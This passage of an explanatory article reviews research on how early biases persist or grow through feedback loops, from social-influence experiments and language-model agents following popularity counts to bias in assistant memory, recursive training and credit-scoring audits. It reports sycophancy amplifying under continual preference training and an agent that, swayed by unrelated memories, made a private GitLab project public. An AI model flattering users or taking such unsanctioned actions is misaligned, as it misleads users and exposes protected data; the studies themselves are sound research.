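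A smaller group of 550 people saw the same false counts, but A's popularity also affected whether they could choose B. For each decision, the software picked two earlier participants at random and offered only the options those two had chosen. If both had chosen A, the software recorded another choice of A without asking anyone. This arrangement resembles a recommender that shows people only what others have already picked. A stayed ahead in two of the seven cases.

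The arithmetic shows why restricted exposure is so powerful. Let *x* be A's share of earlier choices, and let *p* be the chance that a person who sees both options chooses A. The software picks two A choices with probability *x*² and one of each with probability 2*x*(1 − *x*), so the chance that the next recorded choice is A is

*x*² + 2*x*(1 − *x*)*p*

This is larger than *x* exactly when *p* is above one half. In the control group, only 40 per cent of people chose A in the question about an election, and 31 per cent in the question about environmental proposals. With the false counts and restricted exposure, 54 and 55 per cent of those who had a choice chose A, just enough for A's share to grow. With 550 people, chance can move such a figure by about two points, so the election result is borderline.

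Restricted exposure also slows self-correction when A eventually loses. If A starts with 93 per cent and people who see both options choose it only 42 per cent of the time, it still gets 92 per cent of the next choices, because most decisions never include B. When everyone saw both options, A got only about half of the next choices after the same head start. Van de Rijt concluded that lasting errors in culture and markets come mainly from limits on what people can try, and less from an urge to follow the crowd.

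### A small majority can be enough

A worse option can also stay ahead without restricted exposure. *The marginal majority effect* (Gelastopoulos, Analytis and colleagues, 2024), co-authored by van de Rijt, shows that people often respond to which option is in the lead, regardless of the size of the lead. The measure *M* is the jump in the probability of choosing A, the worse option, when A moves from just behind B to just ahead. A second measure, *d*, is the probability of choosing B minus the probability of choosing A when both are equally popular. If *M* is larger than *d*, A can stay ahead indefinitely.

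The proof needs only one step. When the options are tied, people choose A with probability (1 − *d*)/2. Once A is barely ahead, half of the jump adds to this probability, which becomes

1/2 + (*M* − *d*)/2

If *M* is larger than *d*, A's chance of being chosen just above the midpoint is more than one half. Its share there is barely over half, so its lead grows. Suppose 45 per cent of people choose A in a tie and 55 per cent choose the other option, so *d* is 0.1, and that *M* is 0.2. A's chance just above the midpoint is then 55 per cent. If the size of the lead has no further effect, A's share can settle at 55 per cent. An investigator who expects runaway growth would see only a modest, steady majority.

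Gelastopoulos and colleagues tested the condition on 57 questions from three earlier experiments. The worse option finished ahead in at least one copy for 27 of the 28 questions where *M* was larger than *d*, but for only 5 of the other 29. Some of these leads might have faded if the experiments had run longer. Using one part of the data to predict the rest gave similar results.

The comparison also helps explain why experiments have produced different results. In van de Rijt's seven choices, participants saw exact counts, and the worse option never won. In an experiment by Macy and colleagues, Democrats and Republicans said whether they agreed with 20 statements on social issues, seeing only which party had agreed more often so far. For 19 of the 20 statements, the party that was naturally less inclined to agree agreed more in at least one of the eight worlds. The influence of a lead may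 weaken when people can see the leader's share fall from 95 to 60 per cent, but people who see only who is ahead can't tell a 51 per cent share from a 95 per cent one.

A website's designers therefore affect whether errors last when they choose between showing exact counts and marking one item as the most popular. But the theorem and these 57 questions both involve only two options, so they can't provide a threshold for a market such as Music Lab, where 48 songs competed.

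### Weeks of choices and years of deployment

People made all the choices in these experiments, and no model learned from those choices. Hashemi and colleagues cite Glickman and Sharot (2025) as evidence that feedback between people and AI systems can amplify small biases more than feedback among people does. The experiments may therefore understate how much an early bias can grow in a deployed system.

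Short experiments also leave out some feedback loops that matter over years. Music Lab's two experiments lasted 69 and 83 days, but each person could take part only once. Nobody's taste could change through months of hearing the same hits, and no band could quit because of a bad start or use early earnings to improve. The 48 songs never changed, whereas a real music service adds new songs that must compete with established favourites. Salganik and colleagues expected social influence to be far stronger in real markets, where advertising and media attention add to it.

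Self-correction may go further with more time, but that depends on how many choices people make. Suppose A begins with a false lead of 110 to 8 and 40 per cent of later participants choose it. Every hundred choices then reduce its lead by 20, so B catches up after about 510 choices. A busy website might record that many in an hour. The invented lender made fifty loans a year in its district, so it would take about ten years to reach that number, and only if it kept making the loans that could correct its mistake.

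## Experiments with language models that reuse earlier interactions

Language models now make choices like those of the people in Music Lab, such as which product to recommend. Earlier interactions can affect these choices when an agent sees how many earlier agents chose each option, when software retrieves records of past conversations, or when developers retrain a model on text that an earlier version wrote. Researchers can repeatedly reset a model to exactly the same state, which is impossible with people.

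### Counts of earlier recommendations

Hashemi and colleagues rebuilt Music Lab for 13 language models. For each model, they set up one independent world of 1,440 agents and 16 worlds of 720 agents each in which recommendation counts were displayed, for a total of 168,480 agents across all models. Each agent was one run of the model with its own persona, which specified an age, a gender, a country and two favourite music genres. The 48 songs came from a music-generating program, so they were unlikely to be in the models' training data.

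Each agent saw all 48 titles, picked four, read their lyrics and decided which of the four to recommend. Every recommendation raised a song's count before the next agent's turn. Eight worlds had "weak influence", with the titles listed in random order alongside their counts. The other eight had "strong influence", with the most recommended songs listed first. A high count could help a song both when an agent picked titles and when it decided which songs to recommend.

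The main measure is divergence, which compares each song's share of recommendations in a world with counts, *p*, with its share in the independent world, *q*:

*D* = Σ *p* ln(*p*/*q*)

The sum runs over all songs, and *D* is zero if the shares are the same in both worlds. Suppose there are only two songs, with shares of 60 and 40 per cent in the independent world. If counts change these shares to 70 and 30, *D* is 0.02. If they change them to 90 and 10, *D* is 0.23, about ten times as large.

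The researchers also used Music Lab's measure of unpredictability, the average difference in a song's share between pairs of worlds. It rises when different songs win in different worlds. If the first song had a 90 per cent share in every world with counts, divergence would be high but unpredictability would be zero, because the counts would have exaggerated an existing preference and early luck would have played no part.

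All 13 models diverged from their independent choices in both conditions. Their average divergence was about nine times the human figure under weak influence and four times under strong influence. The five reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering, showed slightly higher unpredictability than people, and the other eight showed more than twice the human level.

The table gives correlations under strong influence.

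| Population | First 30 choices and all later choices | Appeal and success |
|---|---|---|
| People in Music Lab | 0.72 | 0.56 |
| Reasoning models, average | 0.88 | 0.69 |
| Other models, average | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| Gemma 3 4B, a small model | 0.998 | 0.12 |

The first 30 agents' choices predicted a song's later popularity better than its appeal did in all 13 models under strong influence, and in all but GPT-5 under weak influence. A high figure in the middle column can reflect shared taste as well as early luck, because agents that run on the same model would often agree even without seeing any counts. But shared taste would raise both columns. In Gemma 3 4B, a song's success had little to do with its appeal, so later agents must mostly have followed whatever the first few happened to choose.

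Music Lab's crowds mostly moved back towards the songs' appeal over time. The language models moved in different directions, and their average change under strong influence was about zero. The eight models without reasoning had plenty of room to improve, since their average correlation with appeal was only 0.34. Hashemi and colleagues acknowledge that self-correction might still appear in a longer run. They also cite a 2026 experiment by Qu and colleagues that suggests why self-correction may be weak. In that experiment, models made more harmful changes in response to peers' wrong answers than useful changes in response to right ones.

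More capable models followed the crowd less. Hashemi and colleagues compared the results with an index of general ability on which the 13 models scored from 1 to 48. The correlation between ability and divergence was −0.85 under strong influence and −0.55 under weak influence, where it narrowly missed statistical significance. Under strong influence, three of the reasoning models were slightly more predictable than people. However, greater ability didn't guarantee that a model would correct itself. The researchers expect models to become less susceptible to the crowd on simple tasks as they improve, but warn that harder tasks or direct pressure from other agents could make them more susceptible.

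Giving each agent 12 picks instead of four reduced divergence and unpredictability, although the main patterns remained. This fits van de Rijt's finding that errors last longer when people see only a few options. Making the models' outputs less random didn't help.

The comparison with people is much less exact than the comparison between models. Music Lab's participants listened to songs and downloaded them, while the agents read lyrics and made recommendations. People could also sample as many songs as they liked. Most of the models showed little of people's preference for songs near the top of a list, so the experiment may understate how much more the models responded to the counts themselves. Nobody has yet given people the same task. Each world also contained copies of a single model, and a mixed group might be harder to mislead.

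### Prejudice in an assistant's memory

Unlike a public count, which affects every later agent, persistent memory can skew one user's assistant without anyone else noticing. *How Implicit Bias Accumulates and Propagates in LLM Long-term Memory* tested this with six models and three memory systems (Mem0, LangMem and Letta). Each assistant answered 100 academic questions in a row and stored every exchange.

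In some runs, another model rewrote up to 30 per cent of the questions to include a prejudice as background while keeping them answerable. For example, a user might mention that an older colleague couldn't learn a new tool while a younger one mastered it at once, and then ask an ordinary question. The researchers tested the assistant at the start and after every 20 turns, using scenarios from a set of 3,776 that covered nine characteristics, including race, gender, age and income. In a typical scenario, the assistant had to predict salaries for candidates who differed only in race.

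For each characteristic, the researchers calculated how far apart the groups' average scores were:

GBV = √[(1/*K*) Σ (*s*ₖ − *s̄*)²]

*K* is the number of groups, *s*ₖ is the average score of group *k*, and *s̄* is the mean of those averages. The researchers call this "generalised bias variance" (GBV), although it is a standard deviation. Before any conversations, DeepSeek-V3.1 gave average scores of 56.2 to Asian candidates, 51.5 to White candidates, 42.3 to Hispanic candidates and 39.0 to Black candidates. The mean is 47.3 and the GBV is 6.9 points. The GBV doesn't reflect which groups score higher, so it would also be 6.9 if the same four scores belonged to the groups in reverse order.

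Bias rose very little in GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash, even when 30 per cent of the questions were biased. It rose more in DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-Next, whose weights are public, but less than that in Llama-3.2-3B, a far smaller model that also has public weights. The researchers suggest that larger models adapt more readily to context and that commercial developers train more strictly for safety, but they didn't test either explanation. In Hashemi and colleagues' experiment, however, one of the smallest models was the easiest to sway. A model's resistance to stored prejudice may therefore be a poor predictor of its resistance to popularity.

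The rise in GBV also depended on the choice of memory system. The next table shows how much the average GBV across the nine characteristics rose by turn 80, when 30 per cent of the questions were biased. It also shows the effect of a protection called dynamic memory tagging, in which a separate auditor model with no memory of its own inspects the stored material and attaches a warning naming any bias it finds. The weak auditor was Llama-3.2-3B, and the capable one was DeepSeek-V3.1.

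| Assistant and memory system | No tags | Weak auditor | Capable auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 with Mem0 | +5.65 | +6.25 | +2.55 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 with LangMem | +2.31 | +1.85 | +1.05 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 with Letta | +1.72 | +1.75 | +0.98 |
| Claude Haiku 3 with Mem0 | +0.72 | +0.50 | +0.35 |
| Claude Haiku 3 with LangMem | +2.43 | +2.55 | +1.10 |
| Claude Haiku 3 with Letta | +0.23 | +0.21 | +0.12 |

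The capable auditor cut the increase in bias by 43 to 55 per cent. With the weak auditor, bias grew more in three of the six combinations and less in the other three. DeepSeek-V3.1 could therefore flag prejudiced remarks when that was its separate task, even though similar remarks skewed its decisions when they appeared as background. A fixed instruction to stay neutral was less effective. With LangMem, it cut the increase by only 4 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 15 per cent for Claude Haiku 3. The instruction often made the model overcompensate for marginalised groups, which also widens the gaps between scores.

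The researchers also tested whether prejudice about one characteristic affected decisions about others. Bias rose in 70 per cent of the pairs of characteristics. For example, remarks that linked poverty to unreliability often went with lower scores for racial minorities. But the 70 per cent includes every increase, however small, and random variation alone would produce an increase in about half the pairs. Prejudice about age, however, often reduced the other biases. The researchers suggest that stories about slow older workers made the model focus on efficiency and give less weight to characteristics such as religion.

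Biased questions arrived throughout the 100 turns. At a rate of 30 per cent, the assistant had stored about 24 of them by turn 80. The study therefore shows that bias grows as the assistant stores more prejudiced material, but it doesn't show that a single early bias grows on its own. Researchers could test that by putting all the biased questions in the first 20 turns and asking only neutral ones afterwards. If the bias kept rising, it would be compounding, and if it fell, the assistant would be correcting itself.

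The experiment also left out part of the feedback loop. The assistant could read its memory during the tests, but the software didn't store the assistant's decisions. A skewed salary prediction couldn't influence the next one, whereas in a real recruitment tool it might.

This missing step could matter more when an assistant rewrites its own memories. Lam, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents*, point out that repeated summarising can gradually distort a fact. In a fixed archive, a mistake affects only the answers for which the software retrieves it, but a mistake in a summary can carry over into every later summary. They propose checking new memories for consistency before storing them. Their argument is conceptual, so they don't estimate how fast such errors grow.

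### Personal habits that change professional decisions

A memory can also do harm without containing any prejudice. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) studied agents that use software tools for a user. For example, an agent may remember that a user likes to skim novels. When the user later asks it to merge two large product catalogues, the agent may choose a quick check of the data instead of a thorough one. The researchers call this memory-induced tool drift.

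One experiment tested eight models on 105 scenarios that combined five personal traits, such as impatience and thrift, with seven professional fields. Each scenario was run with no memories, with neutral memories about everyday life, and with memories that expressed the trait. The experiment measured the share of critical settings that changed from their no-memory values to worse ones. Across the models, the average share ranged from 38 to 83 per cent with the trait memories and from 5 to 12 per cent with the neutral ones. This difference shows that most of the change came from the trait and not from extra text alone.

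Some of the effect came from shared vocabulary, such as "quick" appearing both in a memory and among a tool's settings. Dabas and colleagues tested this by giving each scenario the memories they had written for a different scenario about the same trait. Drift fell to 85 per cent of its original level in Gemini 3.1 Pro and to 41 per cent in GPT-5.4.

They also mixed trait memories with neutral ones and found that even a small proportion of trait memories could cause nearly the full drift. In the invented example of the lender that retrained on all its loans, by contrast, each new year of data diluted the first year's error. A few early remarks might therefore keep affecting an assistant long after neutral memories outnumber them, although an archive of thousands of conversations may behave differently.

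Memory software can make the problem worse by removing context. The drift persisted when three common memory systems handled storage and retrieval. These systems often turned a remark about private life into a general instruction. For example, a preference for cheap flights could become a rule to save money everywhere. The agent would have no way to tell that the rule didn't apply to a hospital's software.

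Real tools offer many settings of this kind. The researchers scanned 6,062 publicly listed tools and flagged 608 as vulnerable. They tested random samples of 50 flagged and 50 unflagged tools, and caused drift in 42 of the flagged tools and 3 of the unflagged ones. In one test, an agent creating a project on the coding platform GitLab changed the project's visibility from private to public, which would have exposed code covered by health privacy rules.

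An instruction to ignore irrelevant memories lowered GPT-5.4's rate from 50 to 33 per cent, still far above its 7 per cent with neutral memories. A separate filter removed every trait memory from the 105 scenarios. But in harder cases, where some personal details mattered, it kept only 61 per cent of the relevant memories and let through 10 per cent of the irrelevant ones.

These rates come from a stress test. Software rewrote each scenario over four attempts to cause as much drift as possible in GPT-5.2, so the rates don't show how often drift occurs in ordinary use. Each test also covered only one decision. The results show that old memories can distort a new action, but not that the distortion grows from one action to the next.

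### Labels that become training data

Retraining can build a skew into the model itself. *Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2023), an early analysis of this problem, considers a model that labels photographs. Users post the labelled photos online, and developers later collect them to train the next version.

Suppose a set of photos shows female health workers, of whom 67 per cent are labelled nurses and the rest doctors. If nothing in the photos distinguishes the two, a model is most accurate when it labels everyone a nurse. If developers then add an equal number of new photos labelled this way, the share labelled "nurse" rises to (67 + 100)/2, or 83.5 per cent. If the model instead assigns that label at random to 67 per cent of the new photos, the share stays at 67 per cent.

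Outputs that resemble samples from a model's probabilities limit amplification because they keep the labels in the right proportions. A model is calibrated if the things it rates as 67 per cent likely happen 67 per cent of the time. But calibration isn't enough to limit amplification if the software always outputs the most likely label, because the labels are then more lopsided than the probabilities behind them.

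Taori and Hashimoto call a model uniformly faithful if the bias of its outputs stays within a small error δ (delta) of the bias in its training data. They proved that this limits the total bias, however many times developers retrain. A simplified version of the argument measures each skew as a difference from the human labels. Suppose the training data have a skew of *B* and the model supplies a share *s* of the new labels, while people supply the rest. The model's own skew is at most *B* + δ, so the skew of the new data is at most *s*(*B* + δ). The skew can no longer grow once

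*B* = *s*(*B* + δ)

This gives *B* = *s*δ/(1 − *s*). The model's skew is at most δ more than this, or

δ/(1 − *s*)

If the model supplies half of the new labels, its skew can reach at most 2δ, and if it supplies 80 per cent, at most 5δ. The skew stops growing because the human labels are independent of the model, and without them there is no such limit.

Taori and Hashimoto tested models on photographs of activities, such as cooking, that mostly showed women. Women made up 70 per cent of the people in the data, but the first model labelled 90 per cent of the people as women. After 16 rounds of the feedback loop, this rose to 97 per cent when the model supplied most of the new labels and 95 per cent when it supplied half. Most of the increase therefore came from the first training, which added 20 percentage points. The feedback loop added five to seven more, though it could have added at most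 ten. For activities that mostly showed men, the labels shifted further towards men, so an average across all activities could have hidden both changes.

Growth was clearer in text generation. The researchers retrained GPT-2, a small early language model, on its own sentences and counted quotation marks as a sign of repetitive writing. With beam search, which looks for highly probable complete sentences, the average rose from 2.5 to 5.7 quotation marks per text. When the model instead sampled each word at random from the more likely options, the average rose only from 0.4 to 0.6.

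Sampling makes individual labels less accurate. In the example of the health workers, labelling everyone a nurse is right 67 per cent of the time, while random labels in the correct proportions are right only 56 per cent of the time. Sampling also preserves any bias already in the human data.

The proof assumes that people keep supplying a constant share of new labels and that the character of those labels doesn't change. Both assumptions have become harder to defend. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers increasingly use models not only to write training data but also to choose it. In one project, developers used a Llama model's ratings to train a filter that selects web pages by their educational value. People may have written the text on those pages, but a model's ratings helped determine which pages were kept, so the text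 isn't fully independent of earlier models.

### Political lean over repeated rounds

Repeated training doesn't always push political bias in one direction. In a 2025 experiment by Wang and colleagues, political bias grew when GPT-2 trained repeatedly on political articles it had written. Kovač, Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs*, found that the result depends on the human-written text that training starts with.

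In one experiment, researchers used tweets by US senators to make five datasets, ranging from entirely right-wing to entirely left-wing. In each of 20 generations, they trained a new small model on a mixture of human and generated tweets and added its output to the pool. A larger language model rated the political lean of the generated tweets. When the human tweets leaned strongly to either side, the generated tweets became more moderate. A moderate lean to the left grew, while a moderate lean to the right reversed.

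All these changes are consistent with a pull towards a single point somewhat left of centre. If that explanation is right, the final lean depends more on the models' own tendencies than on the early skew, and someone who saw only the last generation couldn't tell how the data leaned at the start. Where the centre lies also depends on which model rated the tweets. Over the generations, neutral tweets became more common and extreme ones on both sides rarer, while the proportion of moderately partisan tweets barely changed.

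Kovač and colleagues also trained models on Reddit posts, tweets and Wikipedia paragraphs together, and tested which properties of the human text predicted later losses of quality and variety. Nearly all the effects stayed within one kind of text, so the properties of the tweets did little to predict the quality or variety of later Wikipedia paragraphs. A developer who checks only one kind of output could therefore miss a change in another.

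### Copying a trait and rewarding it

Tests of other traits help explain why some biases grow while others fade. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave models one of seven traits, such as misanthropy, superstitious optimism or sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user). They then trained each new version on the previous version's output. Another model scored the trait's strength on a 100-point scale, and the researchers counted a rise of at least 15 points above the first trained version as amplification.

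When researchers trained a fresh copy of the original model to imitate the previous version, the trait usually stayed the same or faded. It rarely grew, and small changes to the setup could prevent the growth. For example, superstitious optimism grew when the researchers started with 24 examples but almost disappeared when they started with 26. They repeated the 24-example run ten times from the same first version, changing only the random numbers used in later rounds, and the growth never recurred. When they trained models on free-form documents instead of conversations, the trait grew in only 12 of 270 runs.

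The trait grew much more reliably under preference training, in which a model is trained to favour one answer in each pair. Roe and colleagues took the preferred answers from the latest version and the rejected ones from the original model. The trait often grew for several rounds when they kept updating the same model, but mostly didn't when they restarted from the original model each time, even though they chose the preferred answers in the same way.

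Imitation only copies the previous version of the model, and each copy can lose some of the trait. Preference training moves the model away from its starting point, and these changes accumulate if developers never reset the model. In terms of the invented lender example, imitation multiplied the trait by about 1 or less in most runs, while continual preference training often multiplied it by more than 1.

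The preference experiment built in a constant push by assuming that users always like the newest version best. Real users might dislike an extreme version and start pushing back. But the comparison between restarting and continuing doesn't depend on that assumption being realistic, and it suggests restarting as a practical defence. Composer is updated continually, so it is closer to the riskier setting, continuing. Roe and colleagues name sycophancy as a trait that could grow this way, because users may consistently prefer agreeable answers, as OpenAI found with its GPT-4o update in 2025.

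When a trait grew under imitation, the text usually also deteriorated. In one run, the answers turned into strings of lucky emojis. Roe and colleagues consider this deterioration a natural safeguard because developers would notice it. The safeguard was weaker under continual preference training, where the answers stayed fairly coherent, although their sentences became very short.

Other evidence suggests that developers shouldn't rely on a drop in general performance to detect growing bias. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) tested models that predicted people's professions from short biographies and measured the equal-opportunity gap, which is how much more often a model correctly identifies the profession for one gender than for the other. When the models trained repeatedly on synthetic text, the gap generally rose before their scores on a broad test of knowledge fell significantly.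 When they trained on human-written text, the gap stayed between roughly 11 and 13. This independent baseline suggests that the synthetic text caused the increase, rather than repeated training in itself.

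## Loan records and audits of lenders

Theories of lending bias depend on outcomes that lenders never see, and real loan records show how many outcomes can be missing. *Hidden Tails* (2026) covers 390,644 applications that the American online lender LendingClub funded or refused in 2012. LendingClub made 53,367 loans, about 16 per cent of which defaulted. It made none to the 180,903 applicants with credit scores below 660, or to the 23,097 without a usable score. The data therefore contain no loans to comparable applicants for more than half of the applications, so nobody can check predictions about these people against LendingClub's own results.

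Even for credit scores above 660, the files record loans and refusals differently. A loan's record has the midpoint of a range of credit scores and an amount that LendingClub may have reduced, while a refusal's record has a single score and the full amount requested. Some of the differences between approved and refused applicants therefore come only from record-keeping.

### Loans approved at random

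Very few researchers have had data from a lender that approved some applicants at random. In *Fighting Sampling Bias*, Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024) studied small loans that the lender Monedo made in Spain between 2013 and 2019. Several of the researchers worked at Monedo at the time. The data include 39,579 applicants whom Monedo scored and accepted, 18,047 whom it scored and refused, and a random sample of 1,967 who received loans without being scored. Borrowers fell at least three months behind on 39 per cent of the loans to accepted applicants, compared with 66 per cent of the loans in the random sample.

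These figures allow a rough estimate of how many of the people Monedo refused were bad risks. The company accepted between 20 and 40 per cent of applicants. If it accepted 30 per cent, and bad risks made up 66 per cent of all applicants and 39 per cent of those accepted, then the rate among refused applicants was (66 − 0.3 × 39)/0.7, or about 78 per cent. The full range of acceptance rates gives between 73 and 84 per cent. Monedo's model was therefore useful, but roughly one in five of the people it refused would have repaid.

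The estimate is rough because the three groups can't all represent one pool of applicants. Given the data set's mix of accepted and refused applications, the overall default rate couldn't exceed 58 per cent even if every refused applicant had defaulted. The data probably leave out many refusals, or the random loans date from a riskier period.

Lenders rarely grant loans at random because doing so is expensive. In their profit calculations, Kozodoi and colleagues assume that the average loan is $375 at 17.33 per cent interest and, in the main example, that the lender recovers half of what a defaulter owes. The lender then earns $65 on each loan that is repaid and loses $155 on each that defaults. It would have lost about $80 per loan on the random sample, or almost $160,000 in total.

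### What a test on accepted customers gets wrong

Most lenders test a new model on past customers because they know how those loans turned out. *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (Kozodoi, Katsas and colleagues, 2019) compared this test with one on the random sample from the same lender, then called Kreditech. The table shows the results for a model trained only on accepted customers.

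| Measure | Tested on accepted customers | Tested on the random sample |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the model rates a random defaulter as riskier than a random repayer | 73.0% | 80.1% |
| Share of good loans among the 30% of applicants rated safest | 84.4% | 79.4% |

The second measure matters more to a lender, because it describes the loans the model would approve. The usual test, run on accepted customers, predicts 156 bad loans in every thousand, but the random sample gives 206, so the test makes the model's approvals look safer than they are. On the first measure, the test understates how well the model ranks people, probably because the lender has already turned away the most obvious bad risks, so the accepted customers are harder to tell apart.

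The usual test also failed to show which models were better. Kozodoi and colleagues ranked 28 versions of one method by their results on accepted customers and again by their results on the random sample. The correlation between the two rankings was −0.0009. The versions differed only in their settings, so chance may explain much of the mismatch, but the test also failed when the differences were larger. When the researchers labelled every refused applicant a defaulter and retrained the model, its results on accepted customers improved on all three measures. On the random sample, it was the worst of seven methods, and the share of good loans among the 30 per cent it rated safest fell from 79.4 to 72.5 per cent. A lender that assumed all its past refusals were correct would have made worse decisions while its test results improved.

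### Guessing how refused applicants would have repaid

That assumption is the crudest form of reject inference, in which a lender guesses the missing outcomes and adds them to its training data. Other versions use an existing model to label the refused applicants, or give extra weight to accepted customers who resemble them. In 2024, Kozodoi and colleagues tried nine methods on Monedo's data and tested each on the random sample. The next table shows the share of bad loans among the applicants each resulting model would approve, averaged over acceptance rates from 20 to 40 per cent.

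| Treatment of refused applicants | Bad loans among approvals |
|---|---|
| Ignore them | 23.9% |
| Label them all as defaulters | 31.4% |
| Label them with the existing model and a fixed cutoff | 24.6% |
| Give more weight to accepted customers who resemble them | 23.5% |
| Label a selected few (the researchers' own method) | 22.1% |

Only three of the nine methods beat ignoring the refused applicants. The best one prevented about 18 bad loans in every thousand.

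That method first discards the refused applicants least like accepted customers, because a model trained on accepted customers cannot predict their repayment well. It also discards those most like accepted customers, because they add little new information. A simple model then labels only the cases it predicts with the most confidence, marking more as defaulters than as repayers, and a more complex model trains on the enlarged data. The process repeats until the results stop improving. In simulations, the most accurate models used labels for only 3 to 9 per cent of refused applicants. Labelling every refused applicant made the training data look like the full pool of applicants, but so many of the labels were wrong that the models got worse on most measures.

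Changing how the model was tested helped more than changing how it was trained. Kozodoi and colleagues' testing method, Bayesian evaluation, adds refused applicants to the test data. It randomly assigns each of them an outcome, using their score from an earlier model as the probability of default, then repeats the draws and averages the results.

Suppose a new model would approve 20 people. The lender had accepted ten of them before, and one defaulted. It had refused the other ten, and its old model gave each a 50 per cent chance of default. A test on only the accepted customers predicts a default rate of 10 per cent. The Bayesian version also counts the refused applicants, of whom an average of five default in each draw, so it predicts (1 + 5)/20, or 30 per cent. On Monedo's data, this method reduced the typical error in the predicted share of bad loans from 3.6 percentage points to 1.3.

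The researchers then calculated what a lender would gain if it used these predictions to decide how many applicants to accept. Better evaluation added $29.27 of profit per loan, while their reject inference method added $2.97. The larger sum is about 8 per cent of the $375 loan, though they describe it as an 8 per cent improvement in profit. They also put the largest gain at 5.67 cents per dollar lent, which is about $21 on a loan of that size. Because these figures disagree and rest on assumed loan terms instead of Monedo's accounts, they are approximate. On either figure, the lender gains much more from knowing how many of its approved loans will fail than from guessing the outcomes of people it refused.

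Bayesian evaluation can't detect a skew that the old scores already contain. If an old model put a district's default risk at 12 per cent when the true figure was 8, the random draws would also use 12 per cent. In simulations, even with badly distorted scores, the method predicted total losses better than a test on accepted customers did. But a lender could predict its total losses well and still misjudge the risk in one district.

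*The price of a weak shadow variable* (Bücker, 2026) explains why statistics alone often can't repair the missing data. The difficulty arises when approval depended partly on unrecorded signs of how people would repay, such as those from interviews. Researchers can correct for this if they have a "shadow variable", a recorded characteristic that predicts repayment but had no influence of its own on approval. Bücker reanalysed a published credit-scoring study and a second, much larger data set, and found no usable shadow variable in either. Lenders look for characteristics that predict repayment and use them in their decisions, so a characteristic informative enough for the correction has usually influenced approval too. Random approvals avoid this problem because chance decides who gets a loan.

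### Profit gaps at an American lender

The Monedo results describe all applicants together, so they don't show whether the errors fell more heavily on one group. In *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) looked for differences between groups in 79,251 three-year personal loans from 2019 at a large American online platform. Software had made every approval and pricing decision, and the researchers had all the inputs to the lender's risk model.

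Default rates can differ between groups even if a lender treats everyone alike, so a difference does not by itself show bias. Suppose a lender estimates risk perfectly and accepts everyone with less than a 10 per cent chance of default. If the accepted members of one group mostly have a 2 per cent risk and those of another mostly have an 8 per cent risk, the second group will default about four times as often under the same rule.

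Coots and colleagues compared profits instead, as the economist Gary Becker proposed. If a lender prices risk correctly, the higher interest that riskier borrowers pay makes up for their extra defaults, and loans to every group earn about the same. A group whose loans earn more is paying too much for its risk. The researchers measured profit by the annual internal rate of return, the yearly discount rate at which the repayments are worth as much as the original loan. A lender that lends $100 and gets back $108 a year later earns 8 per cent.

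Loans to Black borrowers returned 7.7 per cent, while loans to White, Hispanic and Asian borrowers returned between 8.3 and 8.8 per cent. Loans to men returned 8.3 per cent and loans to women 9.1 per cent. Black borrowers and men therefore paid too little interest for their risk, and women paid too much.

Neither the lender's target returns nor differences in which offers borrowers accepted explained the gaps. The lender sought higher returns on riskier loans, so a safer group could be less profitable. But Black and male borrowers were among the riskiest groups, and the lender's target returns for them were among the highest, so their loans should have earned slightly more than others. In case some groups were better at turning down expensive offers, Coots and colleagues also estimated the returns if every approved applicant had taken the first loan they asked for, and they found the same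 gaps.

The remaining explanation is miscalibration, meaning that predicted default rates don't match actual ones. The lender withheld its own risk scores, so the researchers trained a similar model on the same inputs, without race or gender. Their model underestimated the risk of Black borrowers, slightly overestimated that of women, and was accurate for men and for the other racial groups. The lender's interest rates showed the same pattern. Among people charged the same rate, Black borrowers defaulted more often than White borrowers, and women less often than men.

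A model can make such errors without any prejudice in its data. Suppose 100 borrowers look identical in the lender's records. Eighty belong to a group with an 8 per cent default rate and 20 to a group with a 13 per cent rate, perhaps because the second group has fewer relatives who can help in an emergency. A model without data on group membership predicts (80 × 8 + 20 × 13)/100, or 9 per cent, for everyone. It overestimates the first group's risk by one percentage point and underestimates the second's by four.

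The result for Black borrowers goes against the common worry that lending software exaggerates the risk of minority applicants. Their rates were low only relative to how often they defaulted, so their loans were not necessarily cheap. An overly generous loan can also leave a borrower worse off, as in Liu and colleagues' model, where defaults lower credit scores. The result for women fits the usual worry that the software exaggerates risk.

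When Coots and colleagues added race and gender to their model, its predictions matched actual defaults in every group. Using these predictions, the approval rate would fall by three percentage points for Black applicants and rise by 1.5 points for women, and Black borrowers' average interest rate would rise by 0.8 points. American law forbids lenders to use race and gender in this way. The model's overall ability to rank borrowers hardly changed. Its chance of rating a random defaulter as riskier than a random repayer rose from 66.5 to 66.7 per cent, so a lender that monitored only this figure would have missed the original model's group errors.

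The profit test covers only people who got loans. A lender could refuse half of its minority applicants at random, charge the others a fair rate and still pass. The test therefore can't detect the subprime trap, in which a bank never lends to a profitable group. The platform also had to infer race from surnames and addresses, and gender from first names. Such estimates can make racial gaps look smaller than they are.

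### Why one year of loans can't show growth

The gap of 0.8 percentage points between women and men was measured only once, so there is no way to tell whether it was growing or shrinking. The platform also supplied 125,345 applications from 2021 to 2023, but the researchers had repayment data only for the 2019 loans, so they couldn't calculate returns for the later period.

Even a second measurement would need careful interpretation, because borrowers were still repaying three-year loans from 2019 during the pandemic, and the pandemic may have affected some groups more than others. To attribute a growing gap to a feedback loop, an auditor would also need to know which earlier loans the lender used to train each version of its model.

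A lasting gap doesn't prove there is a feedback loop either. In the example of the 100 borrowers, the lender could retrain the model every year on complete and accurate repayment records, and it would still predict 9 per cent each time. The skew persists because the model lacks a relevant input, so more lending wouldn't correct it, although it would for the locked-in lender.

If there were a loop, the two errors might still develop differently. Where a lender overestimates women's risk, high rates could start an outcome feedback loop or drive safer customers to competitors. Where it underestimates Black borrowers' risk, it sees the defaults on the loans it makes, but a model without race as an input would respond by raising its risk estimates for everyone with similar records. The 2019 data can't show whether either process occurred.

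### Human decisions inside Earnest's models

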